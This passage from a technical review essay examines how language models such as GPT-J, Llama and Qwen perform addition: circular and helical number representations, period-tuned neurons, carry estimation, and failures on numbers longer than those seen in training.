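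| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | **1.12** | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | **4.77** | 2.98 |

On addition problems, the helix had 86 per cent of the effect of the real state and did better than every other approximation tested. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no such effect, so the original's success doesn't come merely from having nine adjustable parameters.

The helix did worse than PCA on division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on the equation. The polynomial did as well as the helix on division, which suggests that the circles contribute little there. The equation result is more puzzling because the answer is just a. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the models' number states have structure that the helix misses.

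They also found that, along the direction in which GPT-J's states vary most, their position changes almost linearly as the number goes from 0 to 99 but jumps at 100, as if the model encoded three-digit numbers separately. They therefore limited their study to two-digit numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a model uses circles, instead of just adding distances along a line, because circles protect against imprecision. On a line, a small error in position can turn 52 into 51 or 53. They fitted a line to GPT-J's states for the numbers 0 to 99, and the fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997). But when they added numbers by adding positions on this line, they got fewer than 20 per cent of the sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80 per cent right.

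### Does the model turn a clock?

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own positions in the text.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the answer.

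At some layers, the helix for a + b, which uses nine numbers, reproduces the effect of the last position's state better than PCA does with 27. GPT-J can solve 80 per cent of the problems with about 1 per cent of the neurons (4,587). The inputs to these neurons rise and fall in waves, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 or 100.

The third step is the addition itself, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they don't know how the model performs it. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities known from small networks, but they could not isolate that calculation in GPT-J. Their experiments are strong evidence that the model represents a, b and a + b in the same code, but much weaker evidence that it uses a Clock, because the Pizza method or a large enough collection of partial rules would produce the same result.

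GPT-J's errors only partly fit this picture. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent are 10 too small and 27.9 per cent are 10 too large. A missed carry would explain an answer that is 10 too small, but only if the last digits add up to 10 or more, and the researchers found that such sums were no more common among these errors than among the others. They think the model forms the helix for a + b correctly but makes a mistake when converting it into an answer. The model's logits vary most strongly with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also get high logits. An imperfect bag of heuristics could fail in the same way if its last-digit rules were more reliable than its range rules.

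The case is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b had less effect on the answer. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing other shapes in the same three families of models. Removing the directions that belonged to its fitted shapes lowered addition accuracy by up to 39 percentage points in GPT-J and 16 in Pythia, but by less than 13 in Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the difference comes from Llama's *gated* MLPs, in which each neuron computes two separate values from the incoming vector and multiplies them.

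### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues examined those gated neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model which month is six months after August, which day is three days after Friday and what time it will be four hours after 18:00, and gave it plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100. The model represents the months in a circle, but it answers the month question by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

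The researchers used interchange interventions on directions in the model's state to find where this happens. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the month or the number of months separately, and the answer changed as predicted at least 93 per cent of the time. Just after it, they could swap the result but could no longer cleanly swap the inputs, so the layer 18 MLP seems to do the adding. A circle of months doesn't appear at this position until layers 22 to 25.

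Swaps between tasks show that the result is a number. When the researchers copied the result from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually answered February. This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model answered 14. Swaps in this second direction produced the expected number more than 60 per cent of the time and never produced the name of a month. They also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March.

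The model converts the sum to a month less reliably than it computes the sum. It answered all questions correctly when the sum was at most 12, but 68 per cent when it was between 12 and 24, and 31 per cent when it was larger. When it wrongly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", the swaps still revealed the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works. A general rule for taking remainders should not become so much less accurate with each additional cycle of 12, so the model may be using a partial table that links numbers to months. The model also does badly when asked directly for a sum modulo 12.

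### Twenty-eight neurons

The researchers then looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output lies mostly in the directions that hold the sum. Using a cut-off chosen by eye, they found 28, or about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that MLP. These 28 included every neuron that passed the same test for months, weekdays or hours, except one in the hours task.

| Task | Intact model | The 28 switched off | Only the 28 left on in layer 18's MLP | Guessing |
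|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums, numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months, adding up to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays, adding up to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours, adding up to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

This effect is much larger than the one Nikankin and colleagues found when they removed one heuristic at a time. But the other layers were working normally in both tests, so the table shows that the 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to addition, not that they can add by themselves. Without these neurons, the model still got 24 per cent of plain sums right, far more than it would by guessing.

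The neurons fall into six groups, whose activity repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 as the sum increases. In the hours task, one period-5 neuron multiplies two readings. The first is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron therefore responds strongly to 15:00 plus six hours. Each neuron's output is like an arrow on its group's circle, whose length depends on how strongly the neuron responds. The group's arrows add up to one arrow that points approximately to the sum's remainder after division by the group's period.

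On its own, this neuron is a good example of a heuristic, since it responds to a narrow set of cases and supports a range of answers, but six such neurons together approximately calculate a remainder for all the cases. The two camps therefore disagree partly about whether to describe the single neuron or the group.

### Working out 18 + 4

To find what time it will be four hours after 18:00, the groups work in parallel. Each one needs only the remainders of 18 and 4 for its own period. In the table, the last column shows which numbers from 0 to 199 are consistent with that row and all the rows above it:

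| Period | 18 becomes | 4 becomes | Sum on the circle | Answers still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all 100 even numbers |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 7, which is 2 | 2, 12, 22, … 192 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 12, which is 2 | 2, 12, 22, … 192 |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 22, which is 2 | 2, 22, 42, … 182 |
| 50 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 22 and 122 |
| 100 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 22 and 122 |

If the remainders were exact, the circle of 100 would make all the others unnecessary. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, suggests that large circles are imprecise. On a circle of 100, 22 is very close to 21 and 23, but on a circle of 2 it is directly opposite both. The article links this imprecision to Weber's law. Feucht and colleagues found some support for the idea when they switched off only the two period-2 neurons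 and the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

The researchers also tried to set the sum directly by moving the model's state along all the relevant circles at once. For instance, to change the answer to "four months after March" from July to June, they moved the sum from 7 to 6. This worked well on average, but only after they made the circles ten times larger than normal, and it failed on some individual questions. Goodfire calls the resulting account "compelling, but incomplete". The numbers the model uses for weekdays also seem to be shifted by four, so that Monday is 5, and Feucht and colleagues can't explain why.

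### Why 114 appears beside 14

The six circles can't distinguish 22 from 122, however precise they are, because all six periods divide 100. Adding 100 to any number makes a whole number of turns on every circle, from 50 turns on the circle of 2 to one turn on the circle of 100, so any two numbers that differ by 100 land on the same points.

Feucht and colleagues observed this confusion. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose, and sometimes 114 became the most likely answer. They call this a "+100 echo" and found it with weekdays and hours too. Their explanation is that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in these tasks because the sums are always small. The two neurons with a period of 100 matter only for plain sums.

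This explanation is consistent with the arithmetic of the circles. The copied circles don't distinguish 14 from 114, and nothing in a question about months does either. Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 alone would repeat every 10 numbers, so they would also produce 24 and 34. Adding a circle with a period of 20 would still produce 34. Since the echo appears 100 away, the copied state must also contain a longer period or some rough indication of size.

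In an ordinary sum, something else must separate 22 from 122. It could be the line in the helix, a group of neurons for the hundreds, or neurons that respond to a range of sums. Copying the directions the researchers chose may leave this signal untouched. If so, 114 should appear mostly when the sum that receives the copy is above 100, which would be easy to check.

### One code or a patchwork?

Goodfire compares the circles to a *residue number system*, which represents a number by its remainders. *Residue Number System Comparison revisited, a software perspective* (2026) describes the usual design, which relies on the Chinese remainder theorem and uses divisors that share no factors. The circles in Llama use divisors that share many factors, so six of them identify only 100 numbers, but these divisors suit a model that learns from decimal text. Fu and colleagues could read remainders from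 the number vectors of a model trained on ordinary text when the divisor was 2, 5 or 10, but did hardly better than guessing when it was 3, 7 or 9.

Many of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described could be parts of this code. A neuron for sums that end in 4 marks a position on the circle of 10. A neuron for sums whose tens digit is 6 marks an arc on the circle of 100, and a neuron for a range such as 150 to 180 could mark a section of the line. These types are common. Naganna and colleagues found addition neurons shared by symbols, code and word problems, and assigned them 808 labels for digit patterns in the result, 596 for its remainder and 387 for its range.

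But the circles don't account for every heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues' example of a remainder neuron responds to multiples of 8, which the circles can't identify in general. The numbers 0 and 100 have the same position on every circle, but only 0 is a multiple of 8. The model may have other circles, with periods that divide 1,000, or this neuron may follow a separate rule. The label could also be wrong, since a neuron needs only a 60 per cent match to receive one.

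The evidence does not show that the addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B is a general algorithm, although *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes it as "truly general and reliable" and sees it as a reason to trust the model on unseen sums. Under the strict definition, an algorithm has to work for numbers of any size, and a fixed set of circles covers only a fixed range. Adding remainders is an exact method for sums modulo 100, but ordinary addition also needs the hundreds, and nobody has explained how the model computes them.

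The alternative is that the neurons form a patchwork, with rules that work only on the numbers for which training produced them. Both readings can account for most of the findings, with different amounts of effort:

| Finding | One number code | A patchwork of rules |
|---|---|---|
| The same neurons add months, hours and plain numbers | Expected, since all these tasks can use the code | Possible, if the rules for small sums apply in every task |
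| GPT-J's errors are mostly off by 10 | The short circles are accurate and the signal for the tens is weak | Last-digit rules are more reliable than range rules |
| GPT-J's number states jump at 100 | Needs a second code for larger numbers | Expected, if the rules depend on the training range |
| Each operation has many neurons of its own | Needs extra steps for some operations | Expected, but the neurons that operations share need explaining |

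I think reuse across tasks is the best argument for a code. Nothing in ordinary text would obviously teach a model to store "six months after August" as 14, and a patchwork of heuristics learned separately for each task would not need to compute that number. The best argument against a single code that explains everything comes from operations other than addition. Remainders can be added, subtracted and multiplied one circle at a time, but comparing or dividing two numbers is difficult because no single remainder shows how large a number is. GPT-J still divides numbers below 100 by 5 with 98 per cent accuracy, and the helix explains this skill less well than PCA does.

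The two readings may also apply to different parts of the same calculation. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarizes a finding by Tianyi Zhou and colleagues that MLPs approximate the size of an answer using features with long periods, while attention supplies remainders using features with short ones. In Llama's layer 18, MLP neurons handle the short periods too, so the roles of MLPs and attention vary between models. But in both cases, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the remainders are more exact than the estimate of size.

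### A sound rule with an imprecise carry

All these sums have answers that fit in one token. Longer sums also need carries, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites reports of attention heads that pass on carries, and of Llama models that add columns in some layers and handle carries in others.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems with three ten-digit numbers each. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. For 123 + 392 + 136, the columns add up to 5, 14 and 11. To write the hundreds digit, the model needs the carry from the columns to the right, which is the whole-number part of

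14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51.

The carry is 1, the digit is 5 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651.

The researchers found that the model's final state varies smoothly with this quantity, which they call the *carry potential*. They propose that the model estimates it with a small random error and then rounds down. If the standard deviation of the error were 0.05, the model would almost never get the carry wrong at a carry potential of 1.51, because the nearest whole number is almost ten standard deviations away. At 0.99, it would carry a 1 by mistake about 42 per cent of the time. Qwen's errors do cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number, and the wrong digit is typically off by one.

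In this account, the model's rule is correct for numbers of any length, and the failures occur because a quantity the rule uses is imprecise. A list of which neurons respond to which sums would not reveal this defect. However, the evidence comes mainly from the last layer, where the model has nearly finished choosing the digit, so it is better evidence of how the model represents a carry at that stage than of how the model calculated it.

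### How to tell them apart

A sharper test of the number code would change some of the circles and leave the others unchanged. The sums 18 + 4 = 22 and 30 + 42 = 72 have the same position on the circles of 2, 5, 10 and 50, and opposite positions on the circles of 20 and 100. Researchers could copy only the activations of the period-20 and period-100 neurons from the second sum into the first, at their original strength. If the groups work as a code, the model's support should shift from 22 towards 72, and the same should happen for every pair of sums that differ by 50. If the neurons are a patchwork, the swap should work in some regions and fail in others. Other layers also contribute, so researchers would need to find and swap the matching neurons there before treating a failure as evidence against the code.

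Researchers could also test the same neurons on larger numbers. Llama reads every number up to 999 as one token, so they could describe each neuron's wave using sums below 200 and then predict its response to sums from 200 to 999. It would be evidence for a code if the waves continued unchanged, and for a patchwork if they stopped or shifted at some boundary. The predictions should be about individual problems, because many different mechanisms could produce the same average accuracy. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) already does something similar for numbers written in different formats, using a circuit identified in advance to predict which problems a model will solve.

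The result could well be mixed. Sasaki and colleagues point out that exact and heuristic computation can coexist in one model. When only the 28 neurons were left on in layer 18's MLP, most of Llama's additional errors came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect they missed some neurons with long periods. The short circles may therefore continue regularly up to 999 while the signals for size are patchy.

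## Do the learned procedures work beyond the training range?

The rule for adding two numbers doesn't change with their length. A child who can add three-digit numbers in columns can add thirty-digit numbers by repeating the same step more often. The natural way to test whether a network has learned an algorithm for addition is therefore to give it numbers longer than any in training. Correct performance on such longer inputs is called *length generalization*. It is one form of *out-of-distribution generalization*, which means correct performance on kinds of input absent from training.

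No finite test can exclude every rule like quus. But a network that fails on numbers one digit longer than those in its training data has not learned a procedure that works for numbers of every length.

### Four ways to change a sum

Length is not the only thing a researcher can change. The sum 47 + 36 = 83 has several relatives:

| Change | Example | Answer | What someone who can add still has to learn |
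|---|---|---|---|
| Longer numbers | 474,747 + 363,636 | 838,383 | Nothing |
| Another base | 47 + 36 in base 8 | 105 | To carry at 8 instead of 10, and new single-digit sums |
| Unfamiliar symbols | DG + CF, where A to I mean 1 to 9 | HC | Which symbol means which digit |
| Another wording | forty-seven plus thirty-six | eighty-three | The number words |

Failures on these tests mean different things. Longer numbers change only how many steps the sum takes, but a model that fails in base 8 may have a correct carrying rule that works only in base 10. A model that fails on number words may not have identified which numbers to add.

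### From nine digits to two hundred

Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues reported in 2021 that transformers trained on addition failed on longer numbers, and recent studies have found the same. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a standard transformer trained on numbers of one to eight digits predicted only 59 per cent of the answer's tokens correctly at nine digits, even though it was given the correct earlier tokens at each step. At 32 digits, every model in the study averaged between 15 and 17 per cent.

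Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes failures on longer sums to the way transformers track position. Attention by itself doesn't register the order of tokens, so designers add a *positional code* that marks each token's place in the text. A network trained only on short sums never has to use the codes for longer distances. Ordinary codes also don't indicate that the tens digit of one number belongs with the tens digit of the other.

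Researchers have since found several ways to extend the range. One is to reverse the digits, so that the network writes the units first. In 2024, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues combined reversed digits with better positional codes and *index hints*, extra symbols that label digits with the same place value. Their networks could add much longer numbers than they had trained on, but success depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

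Two other methods from 2024 build the matching into the positional code. Sean McLeish and colleagues' *Abacus embeddings* number each digit by its place within its own number, so all units digits share a code. Hanseul Cho and colleagues' *position coupling* gives the same label to matching digits in both numbers and the answer. Both methods start the numbering at a random value during training, so training also covers the codes needed for longer numbers.

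In 2025, Nayoung Lee and colleagues instead had a network solve sums slightly longer than those it had trained on, added its answers to the training set, and repeated the process.

| Method | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed digits with index hints | 40 digits | 100 digits |
| Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | 100 digits |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits |
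| Self-generated data | 10 digits at first | 100 digits |

The last result involves less extrapolation than it appears to, because the network never had to go far beyond its latest training data. The other methods show the network which digits belong together, which is part of the column procedure, and leave it to learn how to add and carry. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that without index hints, ordinary transformers still struggle to extend even binary addition beyond the training range.

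*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes a different kind of network that generalizes much further, a learned controller that works through a sum in many tiny steps. After training on numbers of at most three digits, several versions still worked at the testing limit of 5,000 digits, where adding two numbers made up entirely of nines takes 50,070,010 steps. So failure beyond the training range is not inevitable. But the controller had two advantages over a transformer that answers in a single pass. It learned from an expert's individual steps instead of from questions and answers alone, and it could take as many steps as a sum required.

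### Which tasks should extend to longer inputs?

Transformers handle longer inputs well on some tasks. For example, a small transformer can learn to tell whether a string contains more ones than zeros and still be right on strings eight times longer than those in training. One line of theory tries to predict which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs by writing the tasks as programs.

In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to operations that a transformer can perform. Hattie Zhou and colleagues later created RASP-L by restricting RASP to instructions that should be easy for a transformer to learn. They conjectured that a transformer tends to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. Ordinary addition has no obvious short program, because the program would have to calculate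 where the matching digits are and find each carry before reaching the column that produces it. Reversing the digits and adding index hints removes both difficulties.

C-RASP is a related language with a firmer mathematical basis. As Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, it moves information between positions in only one way, by counting:

C(i) = #[j ≤ i : B(j)].

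C-RASP is a programming language whose programs can count how many positions so far meet some condition. To check whether a string has more ones than zeros, a program counts both and compares the totals. The same program works for ten symbols or ten thousand. Huang and colleagues have proved that an idealized learner, which always picks the simplest transformer that fits all the short inputs, would also get longer inputs right on tasks that suitable versions of C-RASP can express.

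Addition is much harder to write this way. To produce the fortieth digit of an answer, a program has to find the fortieth digit of each number, and counting is poorly suited to finding one position in a list that keeps getting longer. C-RASP classifies binary addition as hard for transformers.

Altabaa and colleagues tested whether small transformers trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 could handle larger ones. They tried three model sizes with each of nine kinds of positional encoding. To pass, a single network had to get at least 90 per cent of answers entirely right at every length up to 256. None of the 27 combinations passed on binary addition. With reasoning switched off, five pretrained language models also failed at the longest binary sums.

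The prediction was correct, though perhaps for the wrong reason. Even when the researchers trained and tested networks on numbers of the same length, accuracy on the larger sums varied widely between runs and improved with more examples. This suggests that a solution existed but the networks had trouble finding it. Across all tasks, C-RASP correctly predicted the results of 13 of the 16 length tests, more than any of the six other theories compared. One of its mistakes was on a task in which a network finds the previous occurrence of a symbol and copies whatever came next. C-RASP can't express this task, but 5 of the 27 network designs could still do it on inputs longer than those in training.

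### Knowing every column but not the layout

A network can be trained on every case of the column rule and still fail on longer numbers. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. These sums include each of the 100 pairs of digits both with and without an incoming carry. The network got 92 per cent of them right. When Shintani added one more leading zero to each number, as in 049+007=0056, the network got 0.08 per cent right.

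Including the padded sums in training raised that figure to 44 per cent, but the network still failed on almost all true three-digit sums. It treated the hundreds digit of the answer as a sign of a carry, which makes sense because that digit had always been 0 or 1 in training. Adding training examples aimed at this fault exposed another, in which the network often got the first two digits of an answer right but the last two wrong. After Shintani targeted that fault as well, accuracy on three types of three-digit sum rose to between 54 and 70 per cent.

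A larger network trained on several lengths might handle an extra zero correctly. But the experiment shows why the usual test, which holds back a random fifth of the problems, reveals little about performance on longer numbers. Every column in the held-back two-digit sums also appears in a training sum.

### Six remedies

Barman and colleagues measured the drop in six pretrained language models, from GPT-2 small to Lucie-7B. They trained each one further on 50,000 sums and then tested it on numbers up to four digits longer than any of those. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table shows four of the models:

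| Model | Method | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Ordinary text | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | Column decoder | 6 digits | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Added number code | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
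| Qwen3-0.6B | Ordinary text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Added number code | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Abacus-style positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | Ordinary text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | Added number code | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The column decoder gives the model each number's digits sorted into columns, and a separate component writes the answer starting from the units digit. The added number code keeps the ordinary text and adds each number's value, encoded as Fourier features and a rough size. During training, it also encourages the model to represent carries and columns internally.

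With these remedies, accuracy is close to perfect within the training range but falls steeply beyond it. The drop is clear in Llama-3.2-1B, which got 94 per cent of answers right on sums of up to 15 digits and almost none at 16 or 17. The unaided GPT-2 small is a much weaker example because it had hardly learned addition.

Barman and colleagues tested three more remedies on a different task, judging whether all the numbers in a list are positive, so unlike the first three, these don't provide evidence about addition. They stated a scanning rule in the prompt, trained a network on the intermediate results of the scan, and changed how attention weighs positions. Stating the rule helped Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on short and medium lists, and training on intermediate results moved the drop in accuracy to longer lists, but neither eliminated the drop.

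McLeish and colleagues' Abacus networks also trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, and reached about 99 per cent accuracy at 100 digits. They learned addition from scratch, with reversed digits and a design meant for the task, whereas Barman and colleagues adapted an existing language model. Ni argues that such remedies often can't be transferred to pretrained models, though Qwen's improvement from 0 to 34 per cent suggests that they sometimes can be, in part. How far beyond its training range a network can add evidently depends on much more than the positional code.

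### Better number codes, same collapse

Barman and colleagues found that better internal codes for numbers barely improved Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on sums longer than those it was trained on. After ordinary training, a probe could read the last digit of the sum from the model's state 12.7 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. With the added number code, the probe succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time and always identified whether the sum was odd or even. But the model's accuracy on sums three or four digits beyond the training range rose only from 0 to 0.1 per cent.

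The probes used numbers below 1,000, although the training range extended to 15 digits. The model may have represented the sums of short numbers well but not those of long ones. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate a failure to represent long numbers from a failure to apply the procedure. In either case, a clear circle of ten in a model's state is no reason to expect the model to add longer numbers correctly. The last digit of a sum is also the easiest to extend to longer numbers, because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being added.

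### Looking one column ahead

Most language models write an answer from left to right, so they have to anticipate each carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models estimate the carry from the next column alone.

Suppose a model is about to write the first digit of 147 + 293. The tens digits add up to 13, so there will be a carry whatever happens in the units. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9. Whether they produce a carry depends on the units, and a model that looks only one column ahead has to guess between 3 and 4. In general, if the digits in the next column add up to t, and the largest carry that could enter that column is m, the carry lies between

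⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + m)/10⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The heuristic is certain when the two values agree and guesses when they differ. For two numbers, m is 1, so the heuristic has to guess only when t is 9.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, made errors in the first digit where the heuristic predicts them. They did badly when the tens added up to 9, whether a carry came from the units (246 + 155 = 401) or not (256 + 142 = 398), and did well on the other types of problem. While the models were writing the hundreds digit, a probe could read the units digit of the answer less than 24 per cent of the time. Llama-3-8B writes three digits per token but made the same kind of error between tokens, in sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry from the tens has to pass through the hundreds to reach the thousands.

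Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time, close to the 97.1 per cent they measured for Gemma and 94.6 per cent for Mistral. However, their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, although 9 is the most common, with 10 of the 100 pairs of digits adding up to it. With random digits, the heuristic would have to guess in 10 per cent of problems and would be right 95 per cent of the time overall. When the prompt included a solved example, Gemma got 98.0 per cent right and Mistral 97.5 per cent, so both must do better than chance on the problems where the heuristic has to guess.

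The carry potential that Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B, which also depends on later columns, could explain the difference. The one-column heuristic gives both problems a 50% chance of a carry, but the carry potential is 1.02 for 147 + 255 and 0.90 for 140 + 250. A small error could easily lose the carry in the first problem but is unlikely to create one in the second.

The heuristic becomes less useful as more numbers are added together, because larger carries become possible. With random digits, it requires a guess in 30 per cent of problems with four numbers and 90 per cent with eleven. Accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as predicted, and somewhat further with eight or more numbers. Longer numbers are also a problem, because they have more columns where a guess can be wrong. About 88 per cent of sums of two random 20-digit numbers contain at least one column that adds to 9.

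The heuristic is only a partial explanation, but it predicts which problems a model is likely to get wrong. It may not apply to larger models, which could look further ahead.

### Larger models on longer numbers

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several much larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told the models to write only the answer. Accuracy fell substantially with length in every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Even that version sometimes didn't use code or copied the code's result incorrectly.

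Most errors were of two kinds. In a *misalignment* error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways, so it starts 555,555 + 123,456 as if it were 5,555,550 + 123,456. In a *close carry* error, it carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. The two kinds made up 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63 per cent of GPT-5's.

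Misalignment seems to depend partly on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so any leftover digits form a shorter token at the end. The model was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token. Column addition would not explain this pattern.

Bie and colleagues don't report whether the models could reason privately before answering, so these may not all be single-pass results. Other tests are clearer about this but cover smaller models or broader tasks. Barman and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off and instructions to give only the sum, got 26 per cent of 35-digit sums and 13 per cent of 50-digit sums right.

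Ni tested newer commercial models on 44 number tasks, only some of which were addition. On numbers longer than the benchmark's usual range, GPT-5.4's score fell from 77 to 40 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6's from 82 to 50, and Gemini 3's, on its minimal reasoning setting, from 93 to 63. Gemini used no hidden reasoning on that setting, but its replies averaged 169 tokens, compared with 38 on the high setting, so it may have written out some steps in the reply.

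All of these models have successors, so the figures are a poor guide to what today's best models can do. The results also aren't strict tests of length generalization, because the companies don't publish which lengths appeared in training.

### A slip or a missing rule?

People also make more mistakes on longer sums. Suppose a person who knows column addition perfectly gets one column in 200 wrong. That person will get about 95 per cent of ten-digit sums right (0.995¹⁰) but only 61 per cent of hundred-digit sums (0.995¹⁰⁰). So falling accuracy alone does not show that a person or a network lacks the rule.

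If a model's errors are occasional slips, its accuracy should fall gradually as numbers get longer, with no sudden drop just past the longest numbers in training. Qwen3-0.6B had an accuracy of 76 per cent on numbers of up to 20 digits. If its errors there had been independent slips, equally likely in every column, it should have got more than half of the 21- and 22-digit sums right, but it got none right. Its procedure, or its way of reading the numbers, must have stopped working beyond 20 digits.

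The larger models look more like a person making slips. If a model has a chance p of getting each close carry wrong, independently of the others, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

About a fifth of columns produce a close carry. If p, the chance of an error at each close carry, is 1 per cent, a model would avoid such errors in 98 per cent of ten-digit sums and 86 per cent of 75-digit sums, which have about 15 close carries. Bie and colleagues checked where the first carry error fell in sums with exactly 15 close carries. The positions were often near what we would expect if errors were independent, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models were less likely to go wrong at the last close carry.

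However, independent errors don't prove that a model has the full rule. The one-column heuristic would also produce them, since a model using it in effect makes a separate guess at every column that adds up to 9. To tell the two apart, researchers could compare columns that reach 10 only because of an incoming carry with columns whose digits alone add up to 10. The heuristic would cause errors only in the first group, while a slightly imprecise carry potential would cause errors in both.

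People who add on paper should also have less trouble with these columns, because they work from the right and already know the incoming carry. They can usually find a slip by checking their work, but a child with a subtraction bug who checks by the same method will often get the same wrong answer again.

### Other bases and a missing zero

Adding in another base tests whether a model's carrying rule works only in base 10. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other language models to add two-digit numbers in several bases. The models did much worse in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 than in base 10, though they did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11. This suggests that the models relied more on practice with particular bases than on a general rule that works in any base. However, these models are now old, and most people would also need practice to add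 quickly in base 9.

*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) instead tested whether networks could use zero as a number after seeing it only as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20. The researchers trained networks the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 problems such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, which add and subtract the numbers from 1 to 9. None of the networks could then solve problems such as 3 − 3 = 0 and 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, not even those that had first learned English from text with nearly all numerals removed. Two pretrained models with a billion weights also failed when the researchers replaced all their digits with new symbols.

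Including a few problems with zero in the training set greatly improved accuracy on them. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems included zero, a network that had first learned English got more than 60 per cent of problems with zero right. With 1,024, it got more than 90 per cent right. Networks without the language training needed about twice as many of these examples to do as well.

Zeng and colleagues also left out each of the other digits in turn. The networks did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range, and worst when it was 0 or 9. The hardest digits for networks trained in base 8 were 0 and 7. The researchers suggest that a network can place a missing 5 between 4 and 6, but has fewer neighbours to learn from when the missing digit is at either end of the range.

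This is a demanding test because nothing in the training problems shows that the 0 in 10 can stand alone as a number, so failing it is only weak evidence that a network lacks a rule for addition. People were also slow to treat zero as a number. Babylonian scribes used a mark for an empty place many centuries before the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta set out rules for zero as a number in 628.

### The same sum in words

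*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* finds that the same sum is much harder for language models when it is written as "forty-four plus twenty-two" instead of "44 + 22". The study tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems. It also tested whether the models used the same neurons for problems in words as for problems in numerals.

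To identify those neurons, the researchers estimated how much each one contributed to a model's preference for its answer to 44 + 22 over its answer to 44 − 22. They kept the top 1 per cent for each format and measured how much the lists overlapped:

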